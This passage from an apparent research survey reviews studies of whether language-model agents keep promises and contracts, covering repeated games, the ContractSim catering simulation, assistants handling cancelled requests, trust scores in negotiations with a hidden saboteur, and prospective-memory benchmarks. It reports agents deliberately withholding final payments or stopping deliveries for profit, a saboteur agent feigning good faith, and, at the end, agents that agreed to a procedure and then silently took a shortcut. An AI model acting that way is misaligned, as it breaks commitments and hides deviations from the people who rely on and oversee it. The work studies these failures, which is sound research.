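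In the Prisoner's Dilemma, most of the models cooperated more than people usually do. Five of the seven cooperated in practically every round once they could see at least one earlier round, whereas many people defect even when cooperation would be stable. But each model played copies of itself, which tend to make the same choice in the same situation. Each was also explicitly told to maximize its long-run total payoff, and the Prisoner's Dilemma probably appears many times in its training data. The sharp declines in less familiar games suggest that the perfect scores are weak evidence of how cooperative these models are in general.

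Promise-keeping is harder to compare between people and models. In Charness and Dufwenberg's trust games, most of the people who promised to cooperate did so, while the models in the one-shot study kept to their announcements in 43% of cases. This gap is not clear evidence of a difference in honesty, because the people had chosen to make their promises, and another person would want those promises kept. Neither was generally true of the announcements given to the models.

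### Whether agents defect as the end approaches

Theory predicts that agents will defect as a known last round approaches, but neither set of repeated games tests this. The prompts in Shi and colleagues' experiment didn't say how many rounds there would be, and break rates didn't generally jump in the tenth round. Liu and colleagues' agents believed there was always a 99% chance of another round, so the end never seemed closer.

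Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) come closer to a test in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. They entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma against standard strategies such as tit-for-tat, and varied the chance that a match would end after each round. In their written reasons, the models often discussed how long the match was likely to last, which suggests that they at least took the future into account. But they responded to it differently, with Google's Gemini models exploiting cooperative opponents and OpenAI's models staying highly cooperative even when this served them badly.

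This evidence is more about short games than last rounds. When chance decides the end, no player knows which move is its last, so backward induction doesn't apply. The evidence for late breaches by language models therefore comes mainly from richer settings. For example, GPT-5.2 escalated before deadlines in Payne's nuclear crises, and the simulated customer withheld its last payment. Dal Bó's comparison of fixed and random endings would be easy to repeat with language models. One group would know the number of rounds, the other would play games of the same average length that end at random, and both would make promises at the start.

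## Contracts carried out over many weeks, and who may change them

The customer that withheld its last payment was an agent in ContractSim, a simulation in which Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues had two agents carry out a single contract over 11 weeks. The last payment is due 11 turns after the start, so the time between promise and performance is much longer than in most of the games above. Forgetting is still an unlikely cause of breaches because the agent's prompt includes the full contract every week, so the simulation tests whether agents keep an old agreement that they can still read.

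### A catering contract

In the main version, a caterer supplies pizza, pasta and soup to a customer with $200 to spend. In each of the six odd-numbered weeks, the customer decides how much to pay. In each of the five even-numbered weeks, the caterer buys ingredients, chooses what to make and delivers it. In four of the six variants, ingredient prices vary, part of an order may not arrive, and stock may spoil, so a caterer can fall short even when trying to comply. Neither side is forced to keep the contract, whereas *CoopEval*, a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, uses enforced contracts.

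Sajja and colleagues started new agents on 180 ready-made contracts to separate contract-keeping from bargaining skill. They told each agent in its prompt that it had negotiated its contract, though it hadn't. Agents might treat contracts differently if they had negotiated them themselves, as people did with their own promises in Vanberg's experiment.

The researchers compared language models with three computed strategies. A Rational Complier earns as much as it can without breaking the contract. As a customer, it pays what it owes. As a caterer, it chooses the most profitable order of ingredients that gives it at least a 95% chance of meeting all its remaining obligations, or the safest order if none does. A Rational Exploiter does whatever earns the most against a complier, which in this game means paying nothing or delivering nothing. A Rational Conditional Complier complies until its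 partner breaks the contract, then permanently stops meeting its own obligations.

There are two main measures of compliance. One is the share of weeks in which an agent did what it owed while its partner was still complying, leaving out weeks when it owed nothing. The other is the share of games with a unilateral breach, meaning that the agent broke the contract before its partner did. These are the results against the Rational Conditional Complier, which never cheats first (though as a caterer it occasionally runs short):

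| Role and player | Weeks in compliance | Games with a unilateral breach | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer: Claude Opus 5 | 94.4% | 27.2% | $347 |
| Customer: Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.9% | 44.4% | $356 |
| Customer: GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.1% | 90.0% | $366 |
| Customer: Conditional Complier | 100% | 0% | $344 |
| Caterer: Claude Opus 5 | 85.1% | 41.7% | $54 |
| Caterer: Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.8% | 16.1% | $41 |
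| Caterer: GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.4% | 28.9% | $55 |
| Caterer: Conditional Complier | 99.4% | 2.8% | $49 |

A customer's payoff is the money it has left plus the value it places on the food, and a caterer's is its profit.

### How 83% of weeks becomes 90% of games

GPT-5.6 Sol's record as a customer looks respectable by the week and terrible by the game. If it had an independent 16.9% chance of breaking the contract in each of six payment weeks, the share of games with at least one breach would be

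$$1 - 0.831^6 \approx 0.67$$

The actual share was 90%. Some contracts may have had fewer than six payments due, which would make the expected share even lower. For so few breaches to spoil so many games, GPT-5.6 Sol must have committed about one in nearly every game. Sajja and colleagues observed that it typically withheld the final payment once it had all the food, and a customer that makes five payments and withholds the sixth has complied in 83% of weeks.

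As caterers, the models sometimes broke their contracts even with a customer that always paid. In the games where they did, Claude missed about two of the five deliveries, GPT-5.6 Sol about two and a half, and Gemini about one. This suggests that Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol often stopped delivering for good, while Gemini tended to miss one delivery and then resume.

### Cheating, bad planning and misreading

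Sajja and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the agent's reasoning from the week of each breach and classify its cause. Averaged over the three models, it classified 93.6% of customers' breaches as deliberate, which is unsurprising because paying a bill is easy. It attributed the remaining 6.4% to misreading the contract, for example as excusing the payment.

Among caterers, an average of 55.6% of breaches were deliberate, but the share varied widely by model. It was 89% for Claude, 50% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 28% for Gemini. Two-thirds of Gemini's breaches were planning failures, in which the agent meant to deliver but lacked ingredients or cash, or did something other than what it had planned. A heavier penalty would probably have little effect on these breaches, and a reminder of the contract wouldn't help an agent that has run out of an ingredient.

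One model assigned the labels in a single pass, and Sajja and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. They also left out 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as a customer because there was no usable reasoning for them. If none of those 63 were deliberate, the deliberate share would fall from 95% to 58%. That seems unlikely, because GPT-5.6 Sol withheld the last payment so regularly, which is hard to do by accident.

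Difficulty doesn't explain the breaches either. The researchers varied the contracts so that a careful caterer's chance of meeting every term ranged from about 55% to 95%, and the models broke the easy contracts about as often as the hard ones. Gemini's deliveries could still have improved when its task was easier, because this result is an average over the models.

### Why the last payment is the one to withhold

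One contract shows what tempted each side. The caterer had to deliver two pizzas, two pastas and two soups every production week, for $180 in total. The customer had to pay in successive instalments of $62, $68, $12, $31, $1 and $6.

By week 7, a caterer that had kept to this contract would have made three deliveries and received $173. The other two deliveries would bring in only $7 more, while their ingredients would cost about $48 on average even if nothing spoiled or went missing. A caterer that cared only about profit would stop there. In an example from Sajja and colleagues, Claude delivered on time until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then stopped.

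The customer's position is almost the reverse. If it withheld the $1 due in week 9, it would lose a delivery worth $70 to it. If it withheld the $6 due in week 11, it would lose nothing, because all the food would have arrived. A selfish customer would therefore keep the contract for ten weeks and break it in week 11, because it would have no deliveries left to lose, not because the contract was old.

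A different payment schedule would not remove the problem. Holding back more money would give the caterer a reason to finish, but the customer would also gain more by not paying at the end. The 180 contracts may have been unusually tempting for caterers to break, because the program that wrote them searched for terms with the highest combined payoff if both sides complied and did not favor schedules that discouraged cheating.

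It's debatable whether the agents did anything wrong. The prompt told customers to perform the contract "in a way that maximizes your private utility" and listed $0 as an allowed payment. An agent that withheld the last $6 was following that instruction fairly literally. Sajja and colleagues reply that a rational agent can have reason to comply even in a single game. If the caterer could foresee how the customer would behave, it would refuse to deal with a customer that planned to pay nothing, so the customer would do better by committing to pay and then paying.

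But this argument covers only breaches that would leave the victim worse off than with no contract. A caterer that foresaw losing the last $6 would probably still sign, since it could expect a profit. The researchers acknowledge that neither this deterrent nor the threat of retaliation prevents small, late breaches, and they conclude that compliance may need outside support such as repeated dealings.

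Repeated dealings would not need to be very likely. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol earned $22.30 more than the Conditional Complier, and a customer ends with $200 if neither side performs. If one breach ended all future business, the formula for permanent retaliation gives a threshold of

$$\delta \ge \frac{366.1 - 343.8}{366.1 - 200} \approx 0.13$$

So even a 13% chance of another similar contract would have made it worthwhile to pay in full.

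### Telling agents to keep the contract

Two short additions to the prompt greatly reduced the share of games with a unilateral breach, to between 2.8% and 13.1%. One was an instruction to avoid violating the contract unilaterally and to plan ahead so that the agent wouldn't be forced to. The other was a warning that the game was repeated and that the agent might lose future contracts with the same partner if it broke this one, although there were no later contracts. Advising agents only to plan ahead had no significant effect.

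Compliance cost the agents money. Customers' payoffs fell toward the Conditional Complier's, as we would expect if their extra earnings had come from cheating. Caterers' payoffs ended up well below the Conditional Complier's, so they also complied less efficiently than it did, perhaps because they bought too many spare ingredients. A business that judged its agents by profit alone would have a reason to leave the instruction out.

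The wording of the story also seems to matter. Sajja and colleagues retold one version of the game as a contract for hosting AI models. They multiplied all the sums by 1,000 but kept the incentives the same. Across both roles and all three types of partner, Claude's rate of unilateral breach rose from 32% to 57% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 58% to 70%, while Gemini's hardly changed. The researchers describe behavior across the stories as qualitatively consistent, since breaches remained common in all of them. But Claude's 25-point rise is large for a change of vocabulary and scale, so any single breach rate is a poor guide to what an agent will do in another business.

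When a partner never kept its side of the contract, nearly all the agents stopped keeping theirs, though Claude was slow to stop. As a caterer, Claude lost an average of $19.60 to customers that never paid, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing. A customer that kept paying a caterer that never delivered finished with $55 on average, compared with $144 for one that stopped paying after the first missed delivery.

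### Planning for changes in advance

The agents in ContractSim can't contact each other after signing, so a caterer that loses half its tomatoes in week 4 can't ask for another week. The contract needs contingency clauses for such problems. One might let the caterer make up missing dishes in the next delivery, substitute other dishes, or accept a smaller payment.

In a separate set of 162 negotiations, the models reached agreement 159 times but rarely wrote contingency clauses. About 15% of their contracts left at least one side worse off, on average, than having no deal. In the less profitable version of the game, when prices and supplies were most uncertain, only three of the nine model pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides. Prompting the agents to consider contingency clauses made them add more but did little to raise the chance that the caterer could fulfill the contract.

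Renegotiation would let the two sides deal with problems neither foresaw. It would also weaken the threat to permanently stop performing, since both sides would often prefer to resume. Farrell and Maskin's concept of renegotiation-proofness addresses this problem. Sajja and colleagues leave renegotiation to future research.

### Who can release an agent from its promise

To renegotiate an agreement, an agent must first recognize who is entitled to change it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested this with an assistant in a company's group chat. In a typical case, Alice asks the assistant to book a meeting room called Maple once an agenda is final, and the assistant promises it will. Somebody later cancels the request. After more unrelated messages, the chat receives an automatic notice that the agenda is final, and the assistant must decide whether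 to book the room.

As in the truce between Red and Blue, only the party that received the promise, here Alice, can release the assistant from it, unless she has named someone else to decide or company policy gives another person that power. Wei and colleagues call this right "standing". It doesn't depend on seniority, so a junior colleague whom Alice has put in charge of the booking has it even if her manager doesn't.

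An assistant can fail by carrying out a promise after Alice has released it, or by dropping the promise because someone without the authority to cancel it said to. It is important to measure both errors, because an assistant could avoid either one entirely by always or never dropping promises. The researchers also had a colleague tell the assistant to go ahead with a request that Alice had canceled.

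They wrote 1,440 episodes covering eight kinds of task and report results for six of them. A program checked whether the assistant took the promised action. An LLM judge was needed only for narrower questions, such as whether a message to Alice asked if she still wanted the room, and on that question it agreed almost perfectly with a human (a kappa of 0.94). These are the results when the assistant had no policy on who may cancel:

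| Model | Acted after the requester directly canceled | Dropped the promise, without asking the requester, when a colleague or bot canceled | Dropped the promise when nobody canceled | Acted after a colleague revived a canceled request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 18% | 8% | 94% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 39% | 19% | 8% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 61% | 64% | 67% |
| gpt-6-luna | 8% | 58% | 36% | 72% |
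| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 64% | 31% | 72% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0% | 28% | 17% | 8% |

Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, two of the smaller open models, often carried out promises that no longer applied. In the transcripts, Qwen3.5-9B acknowledges Alice's cancellation, says it won't book Maple, and then books it a few turns later when the agenda is final. It had nothing to gain by this, so it is a lapse, though an unusual one, because the model remembered the promise but lost track of the cancellation.

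Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol never made that mistake when the requester canceled directly, but they obeyed other people too readily. When a colleague of equal rank told them directly not to act, they dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs, respectively. gpt-6.1-sol was more careful with less direct messages from a colleague, checking with the requester in 92% of runs when the colleague hinted that the task was unnecessary and in 89% when the colleague reported that the requester had canceled. It never checked when the requester's manager made the same report.

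The drop rates for promises that nobody canceled help to distinguish obeying a cancellation from forgetting a promise. Llama dropped 64% of these promises and 61% of those canceled without authorization, so the unauthorized cancellations probably had little effect on it. Some promises that nobody canceled were dropped because of a flaw in the experiment. One task asked for an announcement without supplying its text, and several models reasonably asked for the text but never received it. This task accounted for all of the uncanceled promises that gpt-6.1-sol dropped, which were 17% of its total.

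One can also defend the models that dropped promises on a colleague's word. In a real office, a colleague who says "don't book it" often knows something the assistant doesn't, and failing to book a room does little harm. But the assistant could have checked by sending one message to the requester, who would have answered. The defense is weaker still between rival powers, because a third party may have its own reasons for wanting a truce to end.

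### Whether a rule or a record helps

Wei and colleagues then added a one-paragraph policy stating that only the requester, or someone the requester names, may cancel, and that the assistant should check other cancellations with the requester. With this policy, the rate of unauthorized drops fell from 28% to 1% for gpt-6.1-sol and from 64% to 21% for Qwen3.8-27B.

The policy did not help models that had lost track of a valid release. Qwen3.5-9B acted after the requester's own cancellation in 69% of runs without the policy and 75% with it. For gpt-6-luna, the rate rose from 8% to 36%. The policy may have led gpt-6-luna to treat all cancellations as doubtful, since it also began asking some requesters whether they meant to cancel.

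When every prompt included a note listing the open promise and the person it was made to, most models obeyed unauthorized cancellations less often. But Gemma more often carried out promises that the requester or a delegate had released it from, in 74% of runs instead of 53%. The note still listed the promise as open after the requester had canceled it. When the note also included a line recording the release, Gemma's rate fell to 32% and gpt-6-luna's fell from 37% to 3%.

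In practice nobody would be there to write such notes, so the researchers let five of the models keep and update their own ledger of promises. Four of them almost stopped carrying out promises they had been released from, with Qwen3.5-9B's rate falling from 67% to 6%. However, without the policy, the models also recorded releases by people who had no right to grant them, in 42% to 85% of the runs where such a person spoke. The ledger made the models follow their records more closely, so they acted on these false entries too.

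The ledger and the policy worked best together. gpt-6-luna handled 83% of cases correctly with both, versus 49% with the policy alone and 43% with the ledger alone. The other four models improved by between 4 and 10 points over the policy alone, which could be chance. Letting a model reason before acting had a similar effect to the ledger. When it could reason, Gemma carried out promises it had been released from much less often (9% instead of 53%), but without the policy it also obeyed unauthorized cancellations more often.

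The experiment also varied the delay between making a promise and having to act on it, which was either 7 or 26 steps. The longer delay did not make every model worse. When nobody had canceled, Qwen3.8-27B dropped 22% of promises with the short delay and 39% with the long one, while gpt-6-luna dropped 44% and 28%. Each of these figures rests on only 18 runs, so neither change is reliable. Llama showed the clearest effect. After an unauthorized cancellation, it dropped 44% of promises with the short delay and 81% with the long one.

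These assistants had no reason to cheat, which makes the study almost the opposite of ContractSim. It is good evidence that agents can mishandle a promise without temptation, but it can't show what they would do if they stood to gain from a false release. Blue, for example, might be much quicker to accept a third power's assurance that the truce is over if it already wanted to attack. Neither study tests renegotiation, though a model that loses track of a cancellation would probably also lose track of a new date.

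### Trust carried from one deal to the next

Parties that deal with each other repeatedly may also come to rely on one another more or less. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had the same five agents negotiate 20 different projects in a row. Each deal needed four of the five votes. One agent's secret goal was for every negotiation to fail, but it pretended to bargain in good faith.

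The agents couldn't see transcripts of earlier negotiations. All they carried forward was a private trust score for each of the others, from 0 to 1, starting at 0.5. The researchers compared three ways of updating it. In one, the agent counted good and bad behavior and a formula did the rest. If $p$ and $n$ are the accumulated amounts of positive and negative evidence, with older evidence counting for less, the score is

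$$\frac{p+1}{p+n+2}$$

In the other two methods, the agent gave each counterpart a mark $z$ for the latest game, using either a fixed rubric or its own criteria. The new score was 0.7 times the old score plus 0.3 times $z$. Under this rule, a counterpart that started at 0.5 and behaved as badly as possible in one game would fall to 0.35. If it then behaved perfectly in the next game, it would rise to about 0.55, higher than where it started.

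By the fifth game in the main setting, agents gave the saboteur the lowest trust score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the model and the method. Yet having the scores didn't significantly increase the number of deals. The agents did better only when their instructions also explained how to use trust when making proposals and voting, and even then the benefit depended on the model. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal when agents chose their own criteria for trust. The honest agents included either one or two hard bargainers. Both models have since been superseded.

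| What the agents received | Grok-4.1-Fast, two hard bargainers | Grok-4.1-Fast, one | Gemini-2.5-Flash, two | Gemini-2.5-Flash, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 41.5% | 45.5% | 47.0% | 36.5% |
| Scores only | 46.5% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 48.5% |
| Scores and guidance | 53.5% | 68.5% | 47.0% | 52.5% |
| Guidance, with all scores fixed at 0.5 | 36.5% | 49.0% | 41.5% | 31.0% |
| Guidance, with random scores | 46.5% | 55.5% | 46.5% | 33.5% |

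The last two rows show that the guidance helped little without accurate scores. To test whether better scores explained the benefit of guidance, Sarker and colleagues gave Grok the scores it had formed without guidance and then told it how to use them. With one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, depending on how the agents had formed the scores. Grok's original scores were therefore good enough to show which agents to distrust, but Grok had made poor use of them. The researchers call this the trust-agreement gap. With two hard bargainers, the improvement was only 3.5 to 8 points and could be due to chance.

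Under the voting rule, a deal could survive one rejection but not two, so once the saboteur had voted no, any honest agent could block the deal by doing the same. With two hard bargainers, around 90% of Gemini's failed negotiations included a proposal that every honest agent could have accepted, but that failed because a single hard bargainer joined the saboteur in rejecting it. These agents had usually identified the saboteur, but they recognized in only 0.8% of cases that its opposition made their own votes decisive.

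Nobody carries out the deals in this experiment, so the scores measure how an agent bargains, not whether it keeps its word. Even a score based on whether an agent carried out its deals could mislead. As a customer in ContractSim, GPT-5.6 Sol usually makes five payments and withholds one. If a caterer weighted each payment equally, the counting formula would give a score of (5 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 0.75. That looks fairly trustworthy, but a caterer deciding whether to deliver before the last payment would need to know which payment was missing.

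## Remembering an old promise and acting on it

The agents in ContractSim always had their contract in front of them, but an agent in a long game may lose track of an agreement. If Blue attacks Red despite their truce, there are three possible explanations.

- The truce may be missing from the text Blue receives.
- It may be in that text, or in a store that Blue can search, without Blue finding it.
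- Blue may be able to recite the truce and still fail to apply it when writing its orders.

To tell these apart, researchers can check the text and then use a copy of the turn to ask Blue what it has promised Red. Sending Blue the full history would keep the truce in its input, but longer histories often made agents less cooperative in the repeated social dilemmas.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* similarly distinguishes commitment drift, where the intention is absent from later contexts, from binding drift, where the intention and the thing it concerns are both present but the model doesn't connect them. In binding drift, Blue might remember its truce with Red and see an army in Galicia without registering that the army is Red's.

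The distinction is useful, but the experiment behind it is weak. When the researcher removed the store that held the agent's commitments, the agent no longer had a plan to abandon. The software therefore worked out a plan in the background, never showed it to the agent, and counted departures from it. An agent can hardly follow a plan it hasn't seen, so an abandonment rate of 1 is unsurprising. Removing the aid against binding drift left errors at zero because ordinary code already determined which object each action hit, so the experiment never showed binding drift happening.

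### Recalling a fact and acting on it unprompted

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares recall with prospective memory. In a typical case, a user mentions that a cello is in the trunk of the taxi, talks about other things, and then announces that they have arrived. The assistant should remind them about the cello without being asked. The benchmark has 1,265 such tasks, which also cover deadlines, interrupted work, users' own rules and temporary shortcuts in code. To test recall, the researchers added 440 direct questions, such as where the cello is, to the end of the same dialogues.

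GPT-4o answered at least 98% of the direct questions correctly, even when the researchers padded the dialogues to 100,000 tokens. It gave the reminder more than 90% of the time when the dialogue contained only the two relevant exchanges, but less than 40% of the time when the dialogue was padded to 100,000 tokens. In ordinary dialogues, which averaged 2,500 tokens, it gave the reminder 63% of the time, so about half of the drop had already occurred at that length.

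More capable models did better, but they also gave more unnecessary reminders. The table shows how often three models responded correctly in ordinary dialogues and in dialogues of 40,000 tokens:

| Correct responses, 2,500 → 40,000 tokens | Reminder needed | Reminder needed, but the user also asks for something else | No reminder needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 73% → 51% | 37% → 23% | 77% → 72% |
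| Qwen3-235B (with reasoning) | 93% → 62% | 64% → 35% | 63% → 67% |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning effort) | 98% → 93% | 92% → 78% | 44% → 40% |

GPT-5.2 lost only five points in the simplest case, but when the user had already dealt with the problem, it still gave a reminder more than half the time. An agent with the same tendency might refuse to attack Red on turn 25, after the truce had expired.

These results probably overstate how easily an agent would forget a promise, because the cello's owner never asked for a reminder. When Zhang and colleagues added an explicit request for one, GPT-4.1's success rate in tasks about changed circumstances, such as the cello, rose from 57% to 100% in ordinary dialogues and from 31% to 81% at 40,000 tokens. An explicit truce is more like the version with a request, but Blue has to remember the truce while choosing orders for all its units. When the user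 made an unrelated request at the critical moment, GPT-4.1 succeeded 60% of the time in ordinary dialogues and 41% in long ones, even with the explicit request for a reminder.

The wording of a promise also matters. In tasks about users' own rules, where the triggering message usually repeated words from the rule, accuracy stayed at about 90% up to 100,000 tokens. Blue might therefore keep a truce longer if it names the provinces it covers instead of only naming Red, since Blue's orders will name provinces.

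The same problem affects agents that search a store of old messages. Most of these systems look for text that resembles the current message, and "I've arrived" doesn't resemble a remark about a cello. GPT-4.1 scored 60% overall when it received the whole dialogue, but only 41% to 53% with three systems that retrieved parts of it. It scored 62% with a fourth system, which kept important facts permanently in the prompt.

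Long reasoning may also make a model less likely to act on an earlier intention. When Qwen3 had to solve a competition math problem before the triggering message, its success rate fell from about 76% after short solutions to 40% after the longest. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a loss of spare reasoning capacity. They point out that, among solutions of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, the model gave the reminder 47% of the time when it had solved the problem and 38% when it hadn't. That gap is about 1.8 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

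### Tasks carried across a simulated week

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) gave agents tasks that were closer to promises, because each paired an action with a condition for doing it. At each of 80 steps in a simulated week, the agents chose an everyday activity and could also carry out tasks from a menu that included decoys. Some tasks depended on information, such as the time or a new email, that the agents saw only if they checked for it.

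The score penalizes both missed tasks and unnecessary actions:

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of tasks the agent did on time, $FP$ is the number of actions it took when they weren't due, and $FN$ is the number of due tasks it missed. An agent that did 60 of the 81 scored tasks on time and took 20 actions that weren't due would score about 75%.

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight set-ups. In the best set-up, agents could turn on periodic prompts to check for new information. The models averaged 65.1%, and GPT-5.4 scored 79.1%. The abstract mistakenly gives the average as GPT-5.4's score.

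The agents did much worse on tasks that they learned about on one day and had to do on a later one, and even the best set-up completed only half of them. No set-up completed more than 47.2% of the tasks that the user had changed after first assigning them, which suggests that agents could be especially bad at keeping renegotiated agreements. But the week included only seven tasks that carried over to another day, and they may have been harder for other reasons. TriggerBench gives better evidence on the effect of delay, because it keeps the task the same and changes only the amount of text in between.

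Later work on the same simulated week suggests that many of these failures come from how agents store their intentions. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, gave DeepSeek-Chat a list of pending tasks, each with a trigger, an action and a status. Its score rose from 67.7% to 82.9%, and it missed none of the seven tasks carried over from earlier days, whereas it had missed four without the list. Six memory systems with more conventional designs all lowered its score.

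Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, emphasize timing. If a user asks an agent to share some slides once they are approved, a message about revisions may remind it of the request, but it should still wait. Their system separates the intention from the decision whether to act on it now. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system raised the score from 52% to 76% and cut false alarms by more than half. Ordinary retrieval also helped in this study, raising the score to 66%, so retrieval's value seems to depend on the model or how researchers set it up.

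### Duties to act and duties to refrain

Most of these tasks require an agent to do something, whereas a non-aggression pact requires it to refrain from attacking. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, argues that models follow prohibitions less reliably than requirements as a conversation gets longer. Twelve models worked through a scripted debugging session. On turn 2, each model read eight rules for writing its replies, three requiring it to include something and five prohibiting something. Routine turns followed. The user then asked for an incident report, which the model wrote 3 to 23 turns after reading the rules, and a program checked the report against them.

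Gamage has rule-by-rule results for four of the models:

| Compliance, turn 5 → turn 25 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Begin with a status label | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% | 43% → 87% | 100% → 100% |
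| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 60% → 10% | 77% → 63% | 100% → 100% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Never use "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

Mistral's results fit Gamage's conclusion best, since it followed all three requirements on turn 25 but usually broke the ban on bullet points. Overall, though, the four models kept following most of the prohibitions. The large declines were in Mistral's and Qwen's compliance with the ban on bullet points and Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks. Qwen also often omitted the required audit tag, even on turn 5.

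A prohibition seems more likely to weaken when it forbids something the model would otherwise do. For example, a model writing an incident report would probably be more likely to break a ban on bullet points, which suit the format, than a ban on the word "however", which it can easily avoid. If so, an agent should be most likely to break a truce when it habitually attacks or its prompt encourages aggression.

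Gamage also suggests that models may keep following a requirement because they can copy their own earlier replies. A model told to put a status label in every reply can copy the label from earlier ones. A model told to avoid bullet points has nothing to copy, and once it uses them, it may copy the mistake. A truce has the same disadvantage, because Blue could keep it for ten turns without producing any text that mentions it.

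The delay may also be better measured by the amount of text than by the number of turns. In Gamage's analysis, the amount of text predicted failures, while the number of turns made no clear difference. An agent might therefore be more likely to keep a promise after twenty short turns than after five long ones.

Promises of neutrality are also promises not to do something, yet the models in *Democratizing Diplomacy* broke them least often. Those promises had to last only until the next orders, and doing nothing was usually enough to keep them. Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 59% of the time under the original prompt. Increasingly aggressive prompts, the last of which called its units "conquistadors", reduced this to 24%. A test with a longer delay between promise and orders could compare how often Mistral-Small breaks promises of neutrality under the original and last prompts. This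 would show whether it still keeps them when holding is no longer its default.

### Rules that a model can recite but doesn't follow

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, looked for cases in which a model remembers a rule but stops applying it. They gave seven models one standing rule per dialogue, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and tested them between turns 3 and 12. Whenever a reply broke the rule, they asked the model to state the rule in a copy of the dialogue.

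Of the 875 replies, 79 failed, and in 70 of those cases the model could still state the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures. The other six models failed 32 times and could still state the rule in 27 of those cases. The delay had little effect, with an average success rate of 90.9% on turn 3 and 90.0% on turn 12.

Some of the 70 cases may not have been violations, because a reply also failed if it followed the rule but answered the question badly. The breakdown by type of rule also contradicts the overall scores. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, has an overall success rate of 98.4% but no more than 96% on any type of rule. This is a reason to be cautious about the smaller differences in the study.

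In a further test, the six models other than Gemini succeeded 94% of the time on turn 12, 96% on turn 30 and 90% on turn 50. They failed seven of 72 attempts at turn 50, though they could state the rule every time. Five of the seven failures were counting mistakes. A model that miscounts is still trying to follow the rule, so reminding it of the rule wouldn't help much.

*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) offers clearer evidence that knowing the rules and obeying them are separate skills. In its dialogues, users added, changed and withdrew formatting rules. Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly old model, followed 89% of the current rules on the first turn and 65% on the eighth, though part of this decline may be because more rules were in force later on. The researchers then trained it to list the current and withdrawn rules before each reply. In dialogues like those it had trained on, it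 produced the correct list 92% of the time. Yet it obeyed withdrawn rules in 26% of the cases where it could have, up from 11% before training. Further training that contrasted good replies with ones that followed withdrawn rules cut this to 4%.

Listing withdrawn rules in the prompt can make this worse. The untrained Llama obeyed withdrawn rules 33% of the time when they appeared under a heading with an instruction not to follow them, and 8% of the time when the prompt listed only the rules in force. But a note recording a release usually helped Wei and colleagues' office assistants. Perhaps mentioning a canceled room booking doesn't encourage a model to book the room the way mentioning a writing style encourages it to use that style.

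Outdated reminders are a related danger. When Zhu and Yuan kept reminding models of a rule that the user had since replaced, the models followed the old rule 74% of the time. After the researchers updated the reminder, the models never followed the old rule.

Frequent rule changes also make long dialogues harder. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a test of up to 50 turns, average performance fell by 27% from the first turn to the last when users added or replaced rules at random points. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% in three other conditions, including one with a single rule from the first turn.

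### Keeping a story straight under pressure

In a strategy game, other players may try to talk an agent out of its commitments. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script* includes this kind of pressure. One model narrates a story based on a film, while a second plays a character who tries to skip ahead, make accusations without evidence or get around obstacles. A third model ends the run at the first contradiction it confirms.

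GPT-5.2's survival rate of 42% after 20 turns counts every type of contradiction. Over complete runs, which could last 100 turns, it violated a commitment about the plot in 24% of stories. It survived partly because it advanced the plot cautiously. GPT-5.2 lasted 33 turns on average but got through only 10% of the plot, while DeepSeek-V3.2 lasted 16 turns and got through 15%.

GPT-4o-mini violated plot commitments in 26% of stories when the player applied pressure and in 9% when the player cooperated, even though the cooperative stories lasted twice as long. Its risk per turn was about six times lower with a cooperative player. Results from cooperative dialogues may therefore overstate how reliable agents would be with a rival urging them to attack Red.

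Adding a memory system to GPT-4o-mini reduced these violations from 26% to 4% with the uncooperative player. But the share of stories in which the narrator ignored what the player had just done rose from 13% to 38%. The researchers suggest that the system preserved old commitments but summarized recent actions too loosely.

### Lapses without temptation

In most of these tests, including the one with office assistants, a user or system prompt assigned the duty, and the model gained nothing by neglecting it. The tests therefore measure lapses rather than whether a model will break a promise to gain an advantage. Developers also train models to follow users' instructions, and a model may give less weight to a promise it made to a rival.

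*The Compliance Gap* (2026) comes closer to promise-keeping because it compares what agents agreed to do with logs of what they did. Researchers told the agents to follow a procedure, such as opening each file individually. The paper describes agents that agreed to the procedure and then silently used an automated shortcut, which saved them work.

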